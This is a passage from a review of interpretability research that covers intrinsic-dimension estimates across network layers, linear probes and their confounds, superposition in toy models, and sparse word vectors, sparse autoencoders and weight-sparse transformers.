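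A linear estimate of dimension can even depend on the choice of axes. Parallel analysis, one way to decide how many principal components to keep, shuffles each coordinate separately across the inputs and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds that of the matching components in the shuffled data. Suppose all the points lie on the diagonal of a plane and each coordinate has a variance of 1. The first component then has a variance of 2. Shuffling removes the correlation between the coordinates and leaves a variance of about 1 in each direction, so the method keeps one component. If we rotate the axes by 45°, one coordinate has a variance of 2 and the other is always 0. Shuffling now leaves the variances unchanged, so the method keeps no components.

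Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applied such rotations to five language models without changing their outputs. In one control, 1,141 of 1,200 component counts changed, although the variance along every principal component stayed the same. The participation ratio, the entropy, the 95% count and all the nearest-neighbour estimates stay the same under a rotation, because it preserves variances and distances.

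### Making a fair comparison

A reported dimension is most useful for comparing representations of the same inputs, such as successive layers of one model or two models given the same texts. The number of samples, the number of different words and the passages per word are then equal. The researcher still has to use the same estimator and k, and should repeat the comparison at several values of k. If the inputs differ, as they must for nouns and prepositions, the researcher must also check that both sets lie on the same side of N/k. Even then, a difference shows only that the geometry changed at that scale. A linear measure can help show whether the variance became more spread out.

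The absolute estimate of dimension can be trusted mainly when it is low, the sample is large and an independent check is available. Physics provided that check for the double pendulum that Chen and colleagues filmed. The estimate of 24 for the fire had no such check, and it is high enough that both noise and edges could have changed it a lot. Where theory gives no answer, researchers can at least test the estimator on artificial data of known dimension, with the same sample size and similar noise.

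Schulte and Rügamer suggest also checking that a future estimator's values do not rise from one layer to the next. This condition is necessary but easy to satisfy by accident, since an estimator that returned the same value for every layer would pass.

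## Do probes work best where dimension is lowest?

An estimate of dimension can be wrong in absolute terms and still help researchers choose which layers to study. If low-dimensional representations are easier to read, probes should do best where the estimate is lowest. Some results fit this prediction and others contradict it, partly because some researchers compared whole networks while others compared the layers of one network. Schulte and Rügamer's doubts about rising estimates apply to all the layer profiles below. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) also distinguishes an estimator's behaviour from the representation's dimension.

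### Better image classifiers end in fewer dimensions

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families. The estimated dimension generally rose through the early layers and then fell towards the output. In the last hidden layer, it ranged from about 12 in the deepest ResNet to about 25 in AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer tended to make fewer errors on new images (correlation 0.94), where an error means that the right category was not among the network's five best guesses.

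This finding is directly relevant to probes because the output of such a classifier is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. Its accuracy is in effect that of a linear probe for the image's category. The only difference is that the probe and the network were trained together.

Linear dimension did not show the same pattern. In the last hidden layer of one VGG network, the TwoNN estimate was about 18 dimensions, while PCA needed about 200 components to keep 90% of the variance. The PCA count varied across that network's layers in a similar way before and after training, whereas the TwoNN estimate was flat across layers before training.

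The correlation of 0.94 comes from a small set of related networks, and the more accurate ones were also deeper or newer. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, extended the comparison to 51 image models from four families. Models with a lower estimated dimension classified ImageNet photographs more accurately. Their representations were also better linear predictors of the most accurate model's representations and of brain activity in people looking at the same pictures. These relationships were generally strongest when dimension was estimated from small neighbourhoods.

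Model size could explain much of this, because larger models may have both lower dimension and better performance. In one of Yu and colleagues' analyses, the logarithm of the parameter count correlated at −0.76 with dimension and 0.95 with ImageNet accuracy. They also used their earlier results to choose the neighbourhood sizes for the four-family comparison. They used 50 neighbours for accuracy and agreement between models but 1,000 for brain activity, which fits poorly with their emphasis on local geometry.

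### A valley in protein and image models

Comparing layers within one network avoids differences in model size and training data. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) compares layers within transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Three of the models had learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and three to predict the next pixel of an image. Neither task uses category labels, so the last layers have to reconstruct details of the input rather than predict a category.

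In the protein models, the estimate rose to between 20 and 32, fell to between 5 and 7 for a long stretch, and rose again near the end. In the image models, it peaked at between 25 and 32, then fell to about 22 roughly 40% of the way through the model. The two larger image models then had a second, lower peak.

Valeriani and colleagues measured how well each layer groups inputs by meaning, without training a probe. For each input, they found the k nearest neighbours in a layer and counted how many shared its label. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group with a common ancestor whose members can have very different sequences. They left out each protein's closest relatives so that a match could not come from an obvious resemblance. The average share of matching neighbours was about 0.8 in the low-dimensional layers and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images from 300 categories,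 where chance is about 0.003, the share was highest about 40% of the way through the network, at 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 in the small, medium and large models.

This is the best evidence that the low-dimensional layers are the most readable. Estimating dimension requires no labels, so a biologist could use the dimension profile to choose a layer before labelling anything. Searching for related proteins in the low-dimensional layers worked about 6% better than a method that used the last layer.

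In the image models, however, low dimension is not enough to make a layer readable. Their dimension estimates also fall in the last layers, where neighbours share a category less often. The smallest model has no second peak, and so no valley between peaks, but its neighbours still share a category most often at about the same depth as in the other models. The end of the first peak seems to predict readability better than low dimension does.

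### A peak in language models

Cheng and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their five language models. For each passage of 20 tokens (words or word fragments), they used the representation of the last token, the only one that can contain information about the whole passage. In four of the models, the high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

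They then trained small nonlinear probes on every layer. Two tasks tested surface features, namely a sentence's length and which of 1,000 words it contained. Three others required some grasp of syntax or meaning. The probe had to detect whether a sentence had two adjacent words swapped, a noun or verb replaced with a random one, or the order of two clauses reversed.

Probes for syntax and meaning generally reached or approached their best accuracy within the high-dimensional phase. Accuracy on sentence length dropped sharply from around the start of the phase. Accuracy on word content also fell but tended to recover later, probably because the model has to predict a specific next word. Dimension peaks late in OPT, and its probes for syntax and meaning also improved late, so depth alone does not explain why the two coincide.

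Two controls suggest that the peak reflects something the models learned about language. The peak was much lower when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words in the text, although shuffling makes the text less orderly. In Pythia, whose developers published versions from different stages of training, untrained models had no peak, and one emerged as training went on.

Higher peaks also tended to go with better prediction of the next token, but the evidence is weak. Peak height had a correlation of −0.46 (p = 0.09) with surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. Earlier peaks were more clearly linked to better prediction, with a correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01) between the layer where the peak starts and surprisal. Both correlations use 15 data points from only five models, each tested on three collections of text, so the points are not independent.

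Probes for syntax and meaning stayed accurate as dimension fell after its peak, so a successful probe does not require high dimension. The information first becomes easy to extract around the peak, and probes would work just as well on many later layers.

Brain data give a similar result for language. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) used scans of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. In four language models, the layers with the highest estimated dimension were generally the best at predicting brain activity. The correlation between a layer's dimension and how well it predicted brain activity ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. Yu and colleagues found that lower dimension went with better prediction, but they compared different image models rather than layers within a model. Both patterns could hold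 if better models had lower dimension overall while the highest-dimensional layers within each model matched the brain best.

### Why the valley and the peak may both be real

The studies of Valeriani and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues differ in almost every step:

| | Valeriani and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main data | Proteins and images | English text |
| Vector for each input | Average over all positions | Last position only |
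| Estimate of dimension | TwoNN | GRIDE, usually with k from 16 to 128 |
| Test of content | Labels of nearest neighbours | Trained probes |
| Best layers for meaning | Low-dimensional layers after the first peak | Peak layers and most later ones |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the averaging and the neighbour-based test may explain part of the conflict. A simple calculation shows how much the choice of test can matter. Suppose one coordinate of each representation holds its label, +1 or −1, and n other coordinates vary independently of the label and of each other, with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance between two representations is then 2n if their labels match and 2n + 4 if they differ.

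If n is 100, these averages are 200 and 204, while the distances for individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 28, so the label has little influence on which points are neighbours. A linear probe that has learned to ignore the other 100 coordinates is still right every time. If n is 2, points with different labels are always at least 2 apart, and in a large sample nearly every point has many neighbours closer than that, all with its own label. Reducing n from 100 to 2 makes the neighbour test far more successful without adding any information about the label.

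Real layers could work similarly. Information about meaning might become available to a trained probe at the peak, and later layers might then remove unrelated variation, so that inputs with similar meanings end up close together. Low dimension would then help with similarity search but be unnecessary for probing.

The other differences probably matter less, though the evidence is thin. Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging lowered the estimates on a set of small images but left the basic shape of the profile unchanged. In their preliminary test on text, using a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, the profile had three peaks, and neighbouring sentences matched best in sentiment at the first low point between them. This suggests that the conflict is not just a difference between text and other data. Running both tests on the same layers of the same language model would show more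 directly whether the choice of test explains the conflict.

### More complex sentences, more dimensions

If the peak in dimension in language models reflects the analysis of sentences, representations of harder sentences should have higher dimension. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, tested this on six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of which were new to this line of work. The peaks again broadly coincided with where probes performed best.

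In the clearest comparison, one set of sentences joined clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". The other replaced "and" with "that", which puts each clause inside the one before. The two sets share almost all their words, so vocabulary is unlikely to explain any difference in dimension. The nested sentences had the higher dimension in all six models. In most models, the difference appeared just before or during the peak and lasted through the later layers.

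Other kinds of difficulty affected dimension differently. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", because the subject is far from its verb. The harder version had a higher dimension only until about the dimension peak, and in four models the order then reversed. Ambiguous sentences had a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones through most of the network.

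Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing a layer in the peak was especially likely to change the prediction for nested sentences. Unlike a probe, this test shows that those layers affect the output, but it removes everything a layer does, not just its extra dimensions.

A low estimate can therefore mean that a layer has summarised its input well, or that the input contained little to represent. Input length also affects the estimate. The highest estimates came from passages of 100 words, and sentences of 8 to 13 words had much lower ones.

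### Correctness in a few dimensions

A representation can have many dimensions while the part that matters for one question has only a few. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the part that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones in 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset, TruthfulQA, contains correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

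Cho and colleagues measured probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Linear probes on all the activations of the best layer scored between 0.80 and 0.97. They then used the labels to find the few directions most closely related to correctness, and trained probes on those alone. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models.

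| Model | 1 direction | 3 directions | 8 directions | 32 directions | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

In every model, the best number of directions was between two and eight. Cho and colleagues attribute the decline beyond that to directions that carry no information about correctness. But the probe on all of GPT-2's activations outperformed every smaller probe, so extra dimensions are not harmful in themselves. The decline may be due more to how the method selects and fits directions when labels are scarce.

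The dimension of the whole representation was a poor guide to where probes would succeed. It fell from between 20 and 55 in early layers to between 8 and 12 in the best layer, which fits the idea that probes work best where dimension is low. But its correlation with AUC was only −0.43, so it accounted for 18% of the variance in AUC, and finding the few relevant directions required labels.

### What a successful probe shows

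A probe can do well by memorising labels. If the activations for n inputs spread across n − 1 linear directions, a linear probe can fit any set of yes-or-no labels perfectly, even random ones. Memorising can therefore be easier in a layer that uses many directions, which is especially a concern when comparing layers of different dimension.

The random-label tests from the first section, called control tasks, measure this effect. The researcher gives each word a random label, such as a number from 1 to 45, and keeps it the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can predict the labels only by recognising words and remembering their numbers. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, while a simpler probe scores 95% and 70%. The simpler probe's result is better evidence that the representation encodes parts of speech. The control score can also vary from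 layer to layer, since early layers often retain more about individual words.

Control tasks cannot detect a confound, a second property that varies together with the one of interest. For example, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). In layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The three groups had estimated dimensions of 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6.

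But each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so the probe could have been recognising the style of the questions. Sahoo and colleagues subtracted the part of the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy on what remained was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected format and not reasoning, but their test cannot establish this. Each reasoning type had its own benchmark, so subtracting everything linked to the benchmark also removed any linear trace of reasoning type. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance whether the probe had detected format or reasoning, and they acknowledge that the subtraction may remove genuine information. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy is not evidence of separate reasoning modes. Testing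 for such modes would require questions of all three types in the same format.

Cho and colleagues avoided part of this problem by pairing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. A probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54, barely above chance. But probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, they scored below 0.5, although a probe trained on that dataset reached 0.99. The directions of the two probes were almost perpendicular. Training on several datasets at once raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the models with at least a billion parameters, all of which were also instruction-tuned.

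A probe may also detect information that the network never uses, like the weight in the parcel example. Sahoo and colleagues tried to change the model's type of reasoning by adding the difference between two groups' average activations while it answered questions it had previously got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with 31.7% when they added random directions of the same size (p = 0.286). With at most 15 questions, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

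A similar intervention by Cho and colleagues had a clearer result. In a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters, pushing the activations along the probe's direction lowered the error rate on 617 questions to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%. Random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. This direction therefore has some effect on the model's answers, though a modest one for a probe with an AUC of 0.94. Deleting the direction reduced later probes to chance, but this confirms only that the information could be read from the activations.

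To estimate how many dimensions matter, Cho and colleagues swapped a few learned coordinates between correct and incorrect answers and checked whether the predicted correctness also switched. In the five models they tested, this worked best with one to five coordinates. They do not know what any of these coordinates stands for. Their main method for finding the relevant directions picks out a small subspace but not a unique set of axes within it, so rotated axes would describe it equally well, as with slant and thickness.

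## Why can many sparse features be easier to read than a few dense ones?

Even a few coordinates can be hard to name, as Cho and colleagues' were. The main alternative to a compact representation is a longer, sparse one, in which nearly every entry is zero for any given input. If a model has 10,000 clearly named features and only five are active, a reader has five things to think about, which is within Miller's limit. A dense vector of 50 coordinates usually has every entry active, so the reader has to think about all 50.

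A representation is sparse if few of its entries are active for each input, and a feature is sparse if it is active for few inputs. Many properties of text are sparse in the second sense. Hardly any words refer to Martin Luther King, for example. A network can use the same neurons to represent several sparse features, which makes individual neurons harder to read.

### Five features in a plane

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store more features than they had dimensions. Each input x was a list of artificial feature values, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed x into a shorter vector h = Wx and tried to recover it as

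x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction in which h stores one feature. Errors on some features counted for more than errors on others.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were. When all five were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions, is called superposition.

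In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. Suppose each direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Reading h along each of the five directions gives the cosine of the angle to feature 1:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| Reading | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias b can remove the 0.31. For example, if each direction has length 1.2 and the bias is −0.45, the network returns 0.99 for feature 1 and zero for the others. A weaker feature would come out too low, with a value of 0.5 returned as 0.27.

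Two active features can cause a worse error. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, their readings fall to 0.19 because each partly cancels the other. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, gets a reading of 0.62, so the network would report the wrong feature.

How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If the five features are independent and each is active for half of all inputs, two or more are active together 81% of the time. If each is active for 10% of inputs, this falls to 8%, and at 1% it falls to about 0.1%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for reliable superposition: sparse features and some tolerance for interference. It suggests that rare features suit superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

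A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

### Why a narrower layer can be harder to read

Reducing the dimension from five to two makes every coordinate harder to interpret. The network could give each feature its own coordinate if it had five dimensions. When it has only two and feature 1 lies along the first axis, the first coordinate responds to all five features and the second responds to all but feature 1. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. In a language model, for example, one neuron might respond to city names, date formats and program code.

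The usual measures of dimension don't reveal this problem. The pentagon has a lower linear dimension than the version with five separate coordinates. If only one feature is active at a time, both versions have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the points lie on five rays and one number gives a point's position on its ray. PCA can't find the rays either. If the five features are equally common and strong, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so the principal components are arbitrary.

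A narrower layer has fewer neurons, so unrelated features may have to share them. This is a serious objection to narrowing a layer to make it readable, as Elgammal and colleagues did with their classifiers of paintings.

But extra width doesn't guarantee that each neuron will represent only one feature. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) both cite work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that polysemantic neurons can arise by accident even when there is room for a separate neuron per feature. Possible causes include noise and training penalties that encourage sparsity. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how closely their small networks resemble real ones.

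Some dense representations are also readable. Every drawing of a pen stroke has both a slant and a thickness, so the coordinates for these properties are always active, but a person can still read each one separately. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research, distinguishes representations like this, which are composed of independent properties, from those that rely on superposition.

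### Finding the odd word out

Some of the first evidence from people came from word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Two popular methods, GloVe and word2vec, typically produce dense vectors of 300 numbers per word.

The standard test of whether a coordinate has a clear meaning is word intrusion, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for a different kind of language model. A participant sees the words with the highest values on one coordinate, mixed with an intruder whose value is low. If the coordinate has a clear meaning, the intruder should be easy to spot. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied the test in 2012 to sparse word vectors they had made from counts of which words occur together.

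*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) converts existing dense word vectors into sparse ones 10 or 20 times longer. The method approximates each dense vector as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. These weights are the new word vector.

Three judges were asked to pick the word that didn't belong in a list, such as "identity" among "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". They answered 100 questions for dense word vectors and 100 for sparse ones, based on the 25 coordinates with the highest variance in each of four sets of vectors. They chose correctly 57% of the time with the dense vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, where guessing would give 20%. All three judges did better with the sparse vectors, but the size of the benefit is uncertain with only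 100 questions per type.

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used an early sparse autoencoder to turn 300 dense numbers into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. One penalty applied when a coordinate's average value exceeded 0.15. That penalty alone could have produced many small values instead of a few large ones, so they added a second, z(1 − z), which is zero only when a value z is 0 or 1.

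They compared SPINE with the original vectors and with Faruqui and colleagues' method, also set to 1,000 coordinates. Three crowd workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted:

| Starting vectors | Original, 300 coordinates | Faruqui and colleagues' method, 1,000 | SPINE, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The original coordinates scored only slightly above chance. Judges in the earlier study by Faruqui and colleagues did much better on dense vectors, perhaps because they saw only the highest-variance coordinates, whereas Subramanian and colleagues chose the coordinates of the sparse vectors at random. Two of the dense sets in the earlier study also had only about 50 coordinates.

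SPINE's lead over the other sparse method may be partly due to tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of how well the top words on each coordinate fit together, which is close to what word intrusion tests. They ran the other method with its recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for judging word similarity.

### Sparsity, length or the choice of axes?

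These experiments changed several things at once. Faruqui and colleagues' vectors became longer as well as sparser, and "sparser" refers to the share of zeros. The number of active entries, which is what a reader has to consider, did not always fall much:

| Starting vectors | Active entries before | Length after | Share of zeros | Active entries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 270 |
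| Skip-gram (word2vec) | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 240 |
| Global context | 50 | 500 | 98% | 10 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 67 |

In the last row, the average word has more active entries than before, so the judges' improvement can't simply come from having fewer active entries. It may have mattered more that each coordinate responds to fewer words.

Longer vectors seem to be easier to interpret, up to a point. Subramanian and colleagues found that SPINE became less interpretable with 500 coordinates and more interpretable with 2,000 or more, though the longer vectors were much worse for practical tasks. If every word had its own coordinate, anyone could name the coordinates, but the vectors would no longer show that "cat" resembles "dog". A longer vector is also not automatically easier to read. In *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024), people were about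 equally good at finding intruders with SPINE at 1,000 coordinates and a different method at 4,708.

Changing the axes can make vectors easier to read without adding coordinates. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, rotated 300-number word vectors so that each word and each coordinate would have a few large values and many small ones. Like the 45° rotation of slant and thickness, the best rotations preserved all distances and angles, but they made the coordinates clearer instead of mixing them.

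Park and colleagues used an automatic version of word intrusion. They divided the average distance between the intruder and a coordinate's top words by the average distance among those top words. A higher ratio means a more coherent coordinate. For skip-gram vectors, the best rotation raised the ratio from 1.26 to 1.60. Sparse vectors with 3,000 coordinates scored 1.09, lower than the original dense vectors.

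That last result conflicts with the judgments of Faruqui and colleagues' participants, so the ratio may not compare sparse and dense vectors fairly. Two words that share few active coordinates are far apart in a sparse space even if their meanings are related, which would push the ratio towards 1. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the comparison between rotated and original vectors avoids this problem. It is good evidence that the choice of axes matters by itself, although no people took part.

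Sparsity also doesn't guarantee that similar inputs use the same coordinates. Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, call sparse representations "inherently more interpretable", but note that an existing sparse autoencoder for images can represent two members of a class with different active coordinates. They add a penalty that encourages members of the same class, such as boots, to share active coordinates. Their method relies on class labels, as does the semi-supervised digit model that Ross and colleagues tested.

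### Visual patterns in image networks

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran a larger test on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. Each participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated either a neuron or a learned direction, and nine that did not. They then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right half the time.

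The learned directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as sums of a few patterns with no negative values. For each of 80 neurons per network, Colin and colleagues took the 300 photographs that activated it most and broke down the whole layer's activations on those photographs into ten patterns. They tested the pattern that was most often the strongest.

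A participant can sometimes answer correctly without understanding the pattern. If the nine contrasting photographs all show monkeys, the participant may only need to pick the photograph without one. In the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore matched the two groups of photographs by the kinds of object they showed, but they write that this only partly solved the problem.

| Experiment | Single neurons | Learned directions |
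|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, unmatched photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched photographs | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched photographs | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Assuming people either recognised the pattern or guessed, the second row means they recognised it 52% of the time for neurons and 70% for learned directions. The directions also influenced the networks' outputs at least as much as the neurons did, so the researchers did not gain clarity by choosing patterns that the networks don't use.

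The choice of axes also affected which network looked easier to understand. ResNet50 looked clearly easier to understand when learned directions were compared, but there was no significant difference between the networks when single neurons were compared. ResNet50's learned directions were spread over more neurons, which suggests more superposition, so testing its neurons one at a time may have hidden how understandable it was.

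These results suggest that learned directions are easier to understand than neurons, but they don't show that longer descriptions are easier than shorter ones. Each dictionary had only ten patterns, while every layer in these networks has at least 64 neurons of the kind tested. The patterns described only the photographs that activated one neuron, and the researchers tested one pattern in ten. Colin and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether people could understand a full dictionary for a whole layer.

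The same kind of factorisation can also fail. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built a layer of artificial filters that responded to striped patterns of different frequency, angle and phase. They tried to recover these three properties with several methods, using either three or six components. ICA recovered all three, PCA missed angle, and non-negative matrix factorisation found none. Dey and colleagues interpreted the components themselves, knowing what they hoped to find, so this is weaker evidence than a test with participants. But every method used the same number of components, and only the directions differed.

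People may also find a feature easier to understand if it responds to a small part of an image. In an experiment with six vision models, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures the compressibility of maps showing where each feature is active. Models with more compressible maps tended to score better on all three measures of human understanding, but the relationship was statistically significant for only one (p = 0.021).

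### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders became a popular way to look for features in language models. They take the activations h of a trained network and compute

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), h′ = W₂z + b₂.

The vector z holds the strengths of the features, and h′ is the reconstruction of h. In a common version, training reduces

‖h − h′‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

where the first term penalises errors in the copy and the second penalises active features in proportion to their strength. A higher λ gives fewer active features but a worse copy. Other versions keep only a fixed number of the largest entries in z.

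Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Researchers usually keep these columns at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. To name a feature, they look at the inputs that activate it most. They can then add or remove its direction in the network's activations and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the name.

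For the pentagon, an autoencoder with five features could replace the coordinates (−0.81, 0.59) with "feature 3, strength 1". Although describing the whole system now takes five features instead of two coordinates, describing this input takes only one number.

The penalty doesn't always favour the features a person would choose. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and are both active with strength 1. Listing them separately costs 2λ. A single combined feature that points halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, so it costs about 1.41λ. If the two usually occur together, training may favour the combination. In the parcel example, where all the heavy parcels were in a dim room, an autoencoder might learn the feature "heavy parcel in a dim room". That is easy to name, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on the weight or the dimness. (Training can also break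 a continuous quantity into many separate features.)

### Do the features explain the network?

Colin and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Bricken and colleagues found learned features much easier to interpret than neurons in a small language model. One of the study's authors rated 162 neurons and features from examples of text that activated them to varying degrees. But a clear feature could reflect a pattern in the text instead of something the model had learned.

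In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The resulting features received automatic interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. One plausible explanation is that a random network still preserves information about which word it received, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. A high interpretability score is therefore not enough to show that a feature is part of a learned computation. Researchers also need a comparison with a random network or a causal intervention.

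Sparse features have also been disappointing as inputs to probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on sparse features with probes on ordinary activations under difficult conditions, such as few labels or many wrong ones. The sparse probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. This is strong evidence against using sparse features to detect a property that a researcher can already label, but weaker evidence against using them for their original purpose, which is to suggest properties that nobody thought to look for.

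Readable features don't guarantee a readable computation either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to build circuits from such features. The circuits Marks and colleagues built had thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues found smaller circuits in commercial language models, but they had to work out the circuits separately for each prompt, and their method did not fully explain how the models direct attention from one word to another. *Spectral Superposition* cites theoretical results showing that storing features in superposition takes far fewer resources than computing with them, which may help explain the difficulty.

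### Sparse connections instead of sparse activations

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained new language models in which most of the weights are zero, rather than looking for sparse features in a finished network. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. They also limited activations, but much less strictly, leaving about one in four nonzero.

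The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task well. They froze every part of the model outside the circuit at its average activation, so that it could not carry information about the particular input.

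The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall accuracy in predicting code. Part of this reduction may come from counting connections, because any group of neurons in a sparse model has fewer connections within it. But causal tests also showed that the circuits could do the tasks almost alone, and that removing them while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

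The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. Early in the model, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark.

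A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and uses a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute this average. When they tested one, the full model failed as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new and surprising mistake is strong evidence of interpretability in the most demanding sense.

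But they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Many circuits for harder tasks still spread a concept over several neurons. The bracket circuit also stores depth as the strength of one signal, so a person has to understand how strong the signal is as well as when it is active.

The experiments also separate the effects of sparsity and size more clearly than the studies of word vectors do. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the model predicted code less well. When they kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model wider, so that it had more neurons with fewer connections each, the circuits became smaller and prediction improved. More dimensions therefore made the computation in these models easier to follow.

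Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones.

They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These are two hand-picked examples in a model with four layers, so it is too early to tell whether the method could be used to explain a large model.

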